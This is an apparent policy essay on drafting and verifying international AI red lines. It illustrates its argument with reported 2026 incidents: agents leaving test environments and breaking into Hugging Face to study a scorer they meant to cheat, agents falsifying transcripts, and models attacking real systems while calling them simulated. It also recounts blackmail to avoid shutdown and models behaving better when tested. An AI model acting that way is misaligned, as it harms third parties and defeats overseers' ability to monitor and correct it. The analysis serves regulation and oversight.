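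The EU's recent experience also gives the objection some support. The regulation that added the two new prohibitions postponed the rules on high-risk systems, the category just below the forbidden practices, to 2027 and 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. States could easily do the same if they agreed on red lines first and left the other rules for later.

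## Wording a prohibition so that a breach can be recognised

Türk's example of AI that "escapes its testing environment" is good practice for drafters, because developers have published detailed accounts of real cases. To turn it into a rule, they would have to settle who must comply, what act or result is forbidden, what counts as permission, what evidence proves a breach and what must happen after one.

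### The July 2026 incident

Judging by an AFP report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, Türk was probably referring to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in closed environments without internet access, though they could install programs from a shared internal service.

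OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training found ways to leave one another messages on that service and use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, closed some of the gaps and let testing resume.

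The agents were soon online again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to study what the agents had done. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but thought the automatic scorer might detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

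The agents caused real but limited harm. Axios reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to users of two other services and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

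When Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose AI had carried out the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. It published a 37-page technical report in August, but not the exact instructions it had given the agents.

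### A first draft and how it fails

A first attempt at a rule, purely as an illustration, might read:

> A developer must not let an AI system escape from its testing environment without permission.

OpenAI would probably have breached this rule in late May, but it could have disputed this because the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had allowed them to use, and because "escape" could mean that a model copies itself onto someone else's computers. The draft also sets no consequence for a breach, so OpenAI would not have had to stop even if it had admitted one.

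It works less well on incidents at other organisations. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the instructions did not specify which systems they could attack. In the most serious case, the model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. But it is not obvious that a model has escaped when it uses a connection that was left open.

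The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had opened the connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. In the worst, an agent tried to sneak malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stresses that this was not an escape, and AISI is not a developer, so the first draft would not have covered the incident.

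Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same distinction in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. In all these cases, he says, "they weren't being monitored". Whether the agents had breached a rule against escape would therefore depend on how the network was set up, which makes no difference to the people whose systems they attacked.

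### A better draft

A second draft, also only an illustration, drops the word "escape":

1. Any organisation that trains, tests or internally uses a frontier model is its operator and owes the duties below, even if someone else built the model or the test.
2. An operator must not let the model enter or alter other people's computer systems or accounts without the owner's consent, or deceive or threaten anyone outside the test. Attempts count.
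3. The model may use only those outside systems that the operator has approved in writing before the run. An open connection or a working password is not permission, and neither is the model's belief that it is in a simulation.
4. Before testing begins, the operator must check that the model cannot reach anything else. It must monitor the runs live and keep records that the model cannot alter.
5. Records from the operator or the victim are enough to prove a breach, whatever the model intended. An operator that has not kept records must prove that no breach occurred.
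6. At the first sign of an unapproved connection, the operator must stop the affected runs within an hour, and may not restart them until it has fixed the cause. It must tell the regulator and any victims about a breach within a day of discovering it, and may not release the model until the regulator has approved the repair.

Each state would have to apply these duties to its own testing institute as well as to companies.

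| Event | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May: staff see agents online without permission | Probably breached, with no consequence | Breached if the runs continue |
| OpenAI, 27 June: staff see an alert and let the evaluation continue | Adds nothing | Breached, because they did not stop the runs |
| OpenAI, July: agents enter Hugging Face | Breached | Breached |
| Anthropic's four cases | Unclear, because the connection was open | Breached, by the break-ins and the failure to check the connection |
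| AISI, July: agents target real people | Not breached | Breached, by the attempted deception and the lack of live monitoring |

The second draft would have required OpenAI to act about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the early July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen it in May. The one-hour limit should therefore start when any employee sees the warning. An hour is short but achievable, since AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert.

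The clause on intention is there because nobody can reliably establish what a model believed. Without it, a developer could defend almost any breach by pointing to a line in which its model called the target fictional. The Anthropic model that published the malicious software wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted the model's account. Anthropic later reran the model from points within the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on the model's account.

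The models' other statements are no better as evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The victim's records help. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but only OpenAI could show whose agents they were, so a regulator would need both companies' records.

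The draft deliberately excludes misbehaviour that stays inside the testing environment. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. A rule against every out-of-bounds action would therefore put all of them in breach and do little to show a regulator which ones threatened other people.

Developers could reasonably object to the final clause, because one stray connection might halt an expensive training run. Limiting the stop to the affected runs would partly answer this objection. The law should also penalise concealment much more heavily than a breach that the operator finds and reports. Anthropic found its fourth case by searching its old transcripts, and then searched about 481 million more. If every discovery brought a heavy fine, companies would have good reason not to run such searches.

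### Blackmail in tests

Türk's second example, blackmail, comes from experiments with fictional victims. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers had left the model few ways other than blackmail to prevent the shutdown. The programmer Simon Willison reported at the time that the researchers tested 16 models, and models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour in at least some cases.

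In the main blackmail scenario of the original report, *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario was built to tempt the models, so these rates do not estimate how often they would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers knew of no real case.

Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompting methods, ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models. It found no harmful action in 48 runs, although some answers broke off early. The study says that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. The models may have learned about the blackmail scenario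 from published accounts.

Good results on blackmail are also weak evidence about related behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A rule that named only blackmail would not cover any of them.

"AI must not blackmail its developers" is an obvious first draft, but it does not say whether a fictional victim counts. If only real victims count, none of the 2025 runs was a breach, and the rule would do nothing until a model threatened someone. If fictional victims count too, a developer could stay within the rule by never running a difficult test. A better version, again as an illustration, would treat the two cases differently:

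> An operator must not let a model threaten a real person in order to influence a decision about changing or shutting down an AI system. If a model makes such a threat in the required tests, its developer must not release it until the developer has corrected the behaviour and the model has passed a new set of tests.

The 2025 experiments would not have breached the first sentence. If they had been required tests, the second would have made developers retrain the models that blackmailed the executive before putting them on the market. Going by Anthropic's results, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 would pass. The regulator would have to set the scenarios and keep some of them secret so that developers could not train their models for the test. It would also have to decide how many clean runs count as a pass.

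### How much a clean test proves

A model that breaks a rule once in a thousand runs will usually show no breach in a hundred. If it breaks the rule in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually treat a result as implausible if its chance is below 5%. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is therefore the value of *p* at which *n* tests would have a 5% chance of finding no breach. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

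| Clean runs | Breach rate they support | Breaches in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Below 0.0001% | 1 |

Even a 0.1% breach rate would mean many breaches for a widely used model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and at that rate dozens of them would break the rule.

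The 48 clean runs in *Narration-of-Thought* are weak evidence by this standard. Half of them tested blackmail, six per model. Six clean runs are compatible with a true blackmail rate of almost 40% (the 3/*n* shortcut overstates the bound for samples this small). This is not a criticism of the study, which was about prompting, but a regulator could not rely on such a small sample.

No number of test runs can prove that a model will never cross a red line, so drafters would have to choose a breach rate low enough to accept. They would also have to state that meeting this rate is a condition for release and does not excuse a breach in the real world. They should fix the number of runs in advance and make developers report every attempt. A model with a true breach rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a breach. If its developer could repeat the 300-run test 20 times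 and submit only the best result, the chance of submitting one with no breaches would rise to about 63%.

### Why clean runs can mislead

The calculation assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which may be false if it can recognise a test. In one version of the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether its situation was real. It then blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said it was being tested. These statements are imperfect evidence of what the model believed, but the gap is large enough to make an estimate based on tests alone unreliable.

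In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI tested four Claude models as research assistants in 297 simulated scenarios, and none sabotaged the work on its own initiative. If each scenario counts as one independent run, this result supports a sabotage rate below about 1% for each model. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when prompted to, so AISI could not rule out that they had behaved well because they were being tested.

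A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines separately whether models suggest unprompted that they are being tested and whether they can identify a test when asked. A regulator that only searched the transcripts for such remarks would underestimate how often models recognise tests.

Anthropic's models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model in the original incident. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. A regulator could not tell from this whether they would stop if the target were real or convince themselves that it was simulated, as happened in the original incident.

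The second assumption is that trials are independent, and it failed in both July incidents. OpenAI's 1,200 agents shared discoveries and took assignments from one another, so they should not be counted as 1,200 separate trials. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but much of it came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Running the same scenario 3,000 times has a similar weakness, since it provides much evidence about that scenario but almost none about others.

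Tests can also leave out the conditions that cause the behaviour. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products do, and those agents drove the attack, so a test with ordinary reasoning limits might have found no problem. OpenAI concedes in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

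A regulator also cannot assume that a new model will be at least as safe as the last. According to AISI's list of its publications, it reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. A clean result should therefore apply only to the version tested, and developers should have to repeat the tests after substantial retraining.

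### Banning an outcome, a capability or carelessness

Drafters could forbid a harmful outcome, a dangerous capability or a failure to take precautions. The second draft on testing environments combines a harmful outcome with a failure to take precautions.

A ban on an outcome is the easiest to justify, because there is usually a victim and a record of what happened. But it typically applies too late, and if only completed harm counts, whether the ban is breached also depends on luck. In AISI's case, an alert volunteer stopped the malicious code, but a more careless one might have let it through, even though the agent would have behaved identically. Counting attempts as breaches removes the luck, but the rule still has no effect until an attempt happens.

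A ban on a capability would take effect earliest, but it would also prohibit models that had never harmed anyone and would often deprive defenders of the same tools. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model met its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, partly because it had broken out of a web browser's protective sandbox in a test. A ban on that ability would have covered Astra however good its safeguards were. A milder restriction had already hindered defenders in July. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

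Capability is also hard to measure consistently. AISI has built a benchmark for whether agents can break out of closed environments, but another of its 2026 studies found that agents appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power. The same model could pass or fail depending on how much computing power testers allow, so a capability threshold would have to specify the amount.

A duty to take precautions can be enforced before anything goes wrong, but it may turn into paperwork. OpenAI had isolated its agents, installed monitoring and responded to the early July incident, so it could have claimed to be taking reasonable care. AISI notes that the open internet access and disabled safeguards in its own test were common practice in the field. Both might have complied with a law that required only "appropriate" or customary measures. The precautions must therefore be things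 an inspector can check, such as whether a program running inside the environment can reach an outside address, or whether anyone was watching the run.

The best red line for AI escape is a ban on unauthorised intrusion into other people's systems, backed by a separate duty to take specific precautions. Those precautions should be stricter for more capable models. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to use stronger isolation and closer monitoring as soon as it saw Astra's results, including during internal testing, but the model itself would not have been prohibited.

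## Checking whether states and companies comply

Türk asked for independent verification, which means that someone other than the company or state making a safety claim checks it. An agreement on frontier AI would need this for both companies and states. Evaluators would have to check whether a company's models and testing practices stay within the limits. Other governments would want to know whether a state enforces the limits at home and whether it has a secret project of its own. In 2026, outside evaluators gained much better access to companies, mostly on the companies' terms, but no international body checks states.

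### Checking a company

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from outside | Evaluators send a model tasks and score its replies | Dangerous abilities and behaviour that the tests bring out | Abilities the tests fail to bring out; models the company keeps to itself | Yes, widely |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff work inside the company with its models and records | Gaps between public claims and internal evidence | Whatever the company does not show them | Since autumn 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
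| Audits | An auditor compares records and practices with a written standard | Unmonitored tests, ignored alerts, missing safeguards | Falsified records; faults the standard does not cover | In part, without an agreed standard |
| Incident reports | The law makes a company tell a regulator about serious incidents | Breaches the company has noticed | Breaches it overlooks, hides or considers minor | Yes, in California and the EU |
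| Whistleblowers | The law protects employees who report wrongdoing | Deliberate concealment | Anything employees do not know or dare not report | Legal protection in California and the EU, but no international channel |

Most evaluators still test AI models without examining their internal workings. In comments on draft EU rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote that evaluators can typically only send requests to a model and read its replies. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had ten business days of this kind of access to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it could also see the model's reasoning. It took most of its evidence from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. Anthropic could also edit the summary before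 METR approved it.

Tests can prove that a model has a prohibited capability, but they can rarely prove that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluations establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. For example, a model that fails to break into a computer network in a test might have succeeded with a more skilled tester or a better tool.

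Evaluators embedded in a company can do better because they see what the company knows. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access", and Anthropic made a similar commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on those terms.

METR's first findings show why outside review is worth having. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A red line on capabilities would often depend on this sort of judgement, and a company has an obvious interest in the outcome.

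However, the public cannot check METR's reasoning. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Having METR's word as well as Anthropic's is a real improvement for outsiders, but another government would probably want more.

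OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

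Access to staff and their messages would be very important for checking compliance with a red line on escape. An evaluator who could talk to both the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May and the leaders who handled the July outage might have connected the two events, which would have been impossible from testing the finished model alone.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This method would suit red lines well. For example, if a developer claimed that its testing environment was sealed, an evaluator could try to break out of it, read the network logs and ask the engineers about exceptions.

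Governments can sometimes demand access that evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require the company to provide access. This is probably the closest equivalent to a compulsory inspection of a frontier model. In 2026 the Commission was still working out who would be qualified to do this work, and its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent outside evaluators should be. US government testing relies on agreements with companies. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached such agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

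Incident reporting would take fewer resources than any of these measures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the law has a separate category for some models that deceive their developers. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have qualified. A treaty would need a wider definition, which should include any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems.

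A company that wants to hide a breach will not report it, so regulators also need whistleblowers. California mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. An engineer on another team could easily be the first to see an agent online, so the protection should cover everyone on site, including contractors and embedded evaluators.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By November it had over 200 signatures. They asked all frontier companies to accept five conditions:

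1. Evaluators control what they write, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
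4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, yet the terms it accepted from OpenAI fall well short of those in the letter. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access for the six-week pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

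The term that most hinders enforcement of red lines is the ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A rule on testing environments applies before release, when every model is internal. Transluce could find a breach of such a rule and tell the board committee, but could not tell the public. A law would have to give evaluators the right to report breaches to a regulator whatever their contracts say.

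Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, but one of them is Accenture, a consulting firm with which it announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. Choosing Accenture is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

Researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, drafted a second statement, *Trust Needs Evidence*, which came out in October (Pielemeier, 2026). Its 141 signatories, who include people from companies and governments, want shared standards so that evaluations are comparable between countries. This bears more directly on a treaty than access to any one company does. A Chinese finding that a model can't help build a biological weapon would be of little use to the US government if the two countries tested for different things. Pielemeier,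 who compares four open letters in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, also notes that few people signed more than one of them, and sees a lack of coordination in the field.

Some governments have begun work on common methods for testing AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes nine countries and the EU, and published guidance for evaluators in July. The United States is a member but China is not, so the two main host states still have no shared way of testing a model.

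Critics doubt whether the evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders, board members and former employers with the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The Forum has an independence standard, AEF-1, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which may help with job offers.

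His point about future access is the most serious, because it would affect even an evaluator with no ties to the industry. A company that can choose its evaluators can stop inviting them. The best remedy is for a regulator to assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. No company could then punish a bad report by choosing someone else, although this would not create more experts, and some would still have friends at the companies.

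### Checking a state

Even excellent evaluators in California would not reassure the Chinese government if it suspected the US government of running a secret project, and the US government would have the same worry about China. Governments would need evidence that they could gather or check themselves.

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
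| Declared data centres | States list large sites, their chips and their power supply | Contradictions with other evidence | Sites left off the list | Not as an international register |
| Chip records | Makers and owners log each advanced chip from factory to disposal | Missing chips and large diversions | Smuggled chips, older stock and secret production | Only sales records and export licences |
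| Remote sensing | Satellites photograph buildings and measure heat | Construction and operation of very large sites | What the chips compute; small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips, read logs and question staff | False declarations and unexplained use | Undeclared sites; activity between visits | Not for AI |
| Monitoring devices | Hardware in or beside the chips records how owners use them | Large training runs at declared sites | Chips without devices; successful tampering | Mostly at the research stage |
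| Informants and intelligence | Insiders talk, or agencies intercept communications | Hidden projects | Anything that stays secret; the evidence may be hard to share | Yes, nationally |

These methods rely on the thousands of specialised chips and the large amount of electricity needed to train a frontier model. The supply-chain states that Türk addressed would be especially useful sources of chip records. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Their records would give inspectors a total to compare with what states declare. But China is building up its own production, so the records would cover a smaller share of its chips over time.

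Researchers have recently been fairly optimistic about combining verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them, though this makes an agreement more intrusive. For example, if no trustworthy device can report what a chip is doing, inspectors can visit the data centre and check its records.

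*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to fail for different reasons. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all six about 1.6% of the time (½⁶). But a secret data centre with unregistered chips could defeat all the hardware layers at once. States would then depend on the three human layers, and a whistleblower in a secret government project might face prosecution for treason.

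States' confidence would therefore depend heavily on what they were checking. They could be quite sure whether a very large data centre exists. With inspections, they could be reasonably sure how many chips it holds, but less sure what those chips had computed. They could never rule out a smaller, hidden site.

### What a count of chips can prove

The amount of computing used to train a model, its training compute, is the number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation:

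10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the site performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. To reach 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model, it needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

It would take 29 days to pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A site with ten times as many chips would reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

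An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has to estimate utilisation. If the count is accurate to within 10% and utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the total for 10,000 chips over 100 days lies between 2.3 and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is precise enough to catch a gross violation but not to settle a close case. It is better to assume 100% utilisation, the worst case. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors who came every 100 days could find a run before it exceeded the limit, provided they could tell when it had started. For 100,000 chips they would have to come at least every 11 days, and permanent monitoring would make more sense.

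Satellites might not help much with the smaller site, because ten thousand chips and their cooling draw very roughly 15 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. A state could also split a training run across several such sites.

Compute is also a poor measure of danger, and it is getting worse because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and the example site could reach it in 96 days instead of 289. A fixed treaty threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. Algorithms may also be improving faster, since companies now use AI to speed up their own research, an effect METR went to Anthropic to assess.

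Developers also use computing power after the initial training, both to train models further by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and to let finished models reason for longer before answering. A threshold that counts only the initial run omits both. Counting everything is difficult because training a model on tasks involves much the same computation as running one for customers, so an inspector could not easily use power consumption or network traffic to tell them apart. A developer can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities, using far less compute, by training it on the large model's answers.

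Training compute is not directly connected to a model's behaviour either. Of two models trained with 10²⁶ operations, one may try to leave a testing environment and the other may not. Inspectors should therefore use compute thresholds to choose which sites and models to look at first, not to define the red line itself. A standing technical body should be able to lower the thresholds without a new treaty.

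### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only to states that accept it.

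The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects private industry, which makes it a closer model for AI. Its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none has. Declarations were a weak point here too. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

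The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, whose scale became clear to Western governments mainly through defectors from 1989 onwards. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not.

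Several features of the nuclear and chemical systems would work for AI. States could declare sites and stocks of chips, and inspectors could compare these with suppliers' records. Routine visits to private companies, a permanent technical staff and the right to demand a special inspection would also work. The Iraqi and Syrian cases suggest that inspectors need access to undeclared sites from the start.

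Inspectors would have less physical evidence for AI than for nuclear or chemical weapons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls each year as software improves. Nuclear and chemical work leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards, while an AI developer can delete a log or copy a finished model to a portable drive within hours. Training a frontier model still resembles nuclear work because it requires a scarce input and large sites. A finished model is closer to the biological case, because it is small and easy to copy, and the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes.

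The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules would not work for an AI agreement. The treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI agreement with the same exemption would not require full inspections of these two countries, which most need checking.

### Trade and military secrets

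A developer's training methods and the file containing its finished model may be worth billions, and an inspector working for a rival would be well placed to steal them. Governments would worry just as much about inspections of data centres that also do military work. The fear that inspectors will steal secrets is reasonable, and it helped to defeat the biological protocol. Anthropic's redactions show that companies worry about leaks even when the evaluator is a non-profit they invited.

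The chemical weapons treaty deals with this through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also log off its computers. That would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, so negotiators would also need technical methods.

In one such method, the developer keeps a detailed log of its training run and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each part. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the contents, but changing any part later would change its fingerprint. Inspectors choose parts at random, and a sealed computer at the developer's site repeats the calculations and reports only whether the results match the log. If the developer had falsified one part in twenty, checking 60 parts would expose it about 95% of the time. The sealed computer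 could also run secret safety tests and report only a pass or a fail.

Both sides would have to trust that computer. An American company would fear that a Chinese device might secretly copy its model, and China would fear that an American one might always report a match. The two sides could agree on a design, build many copies and each take apart a random sample before using the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that many of the technologies it describes still need to be built or tested against determined attackers. Even a perfect match would prove only that the log was genuine for the chips it covered, and would not rule out violations at a second data centre.

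Governments could exempt some military computing from inspection without undermining the inspection system. A closed facility with 1,000 of the chips in the example would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, even at full utilisation. Inspectors could count the chips entering the facility without seeing what they were used for. Negotiators would have to cap the total number of exempt chips in each country, because ten such facilities linked together would have as much computing power as the site in the example. They would also have to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

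## Giving a red line legal force

Even a well-worded rule with good inspectors does not bind any government until states give it legal force. They could do this for AI in five main ways. Some would let one reluctant government block all the others, and others would probably leave out the governments that matter most.

| Route | Forum | Decision rule | Likely speed | Whom it binds | Who can block it |
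|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | A General Assembly committee, or a conference of willing states | Negotiators choose it; often a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | One to two years among willing states, about five through the UN | States that ratify it | Nobody, if states can vote; any participant, under consensus |
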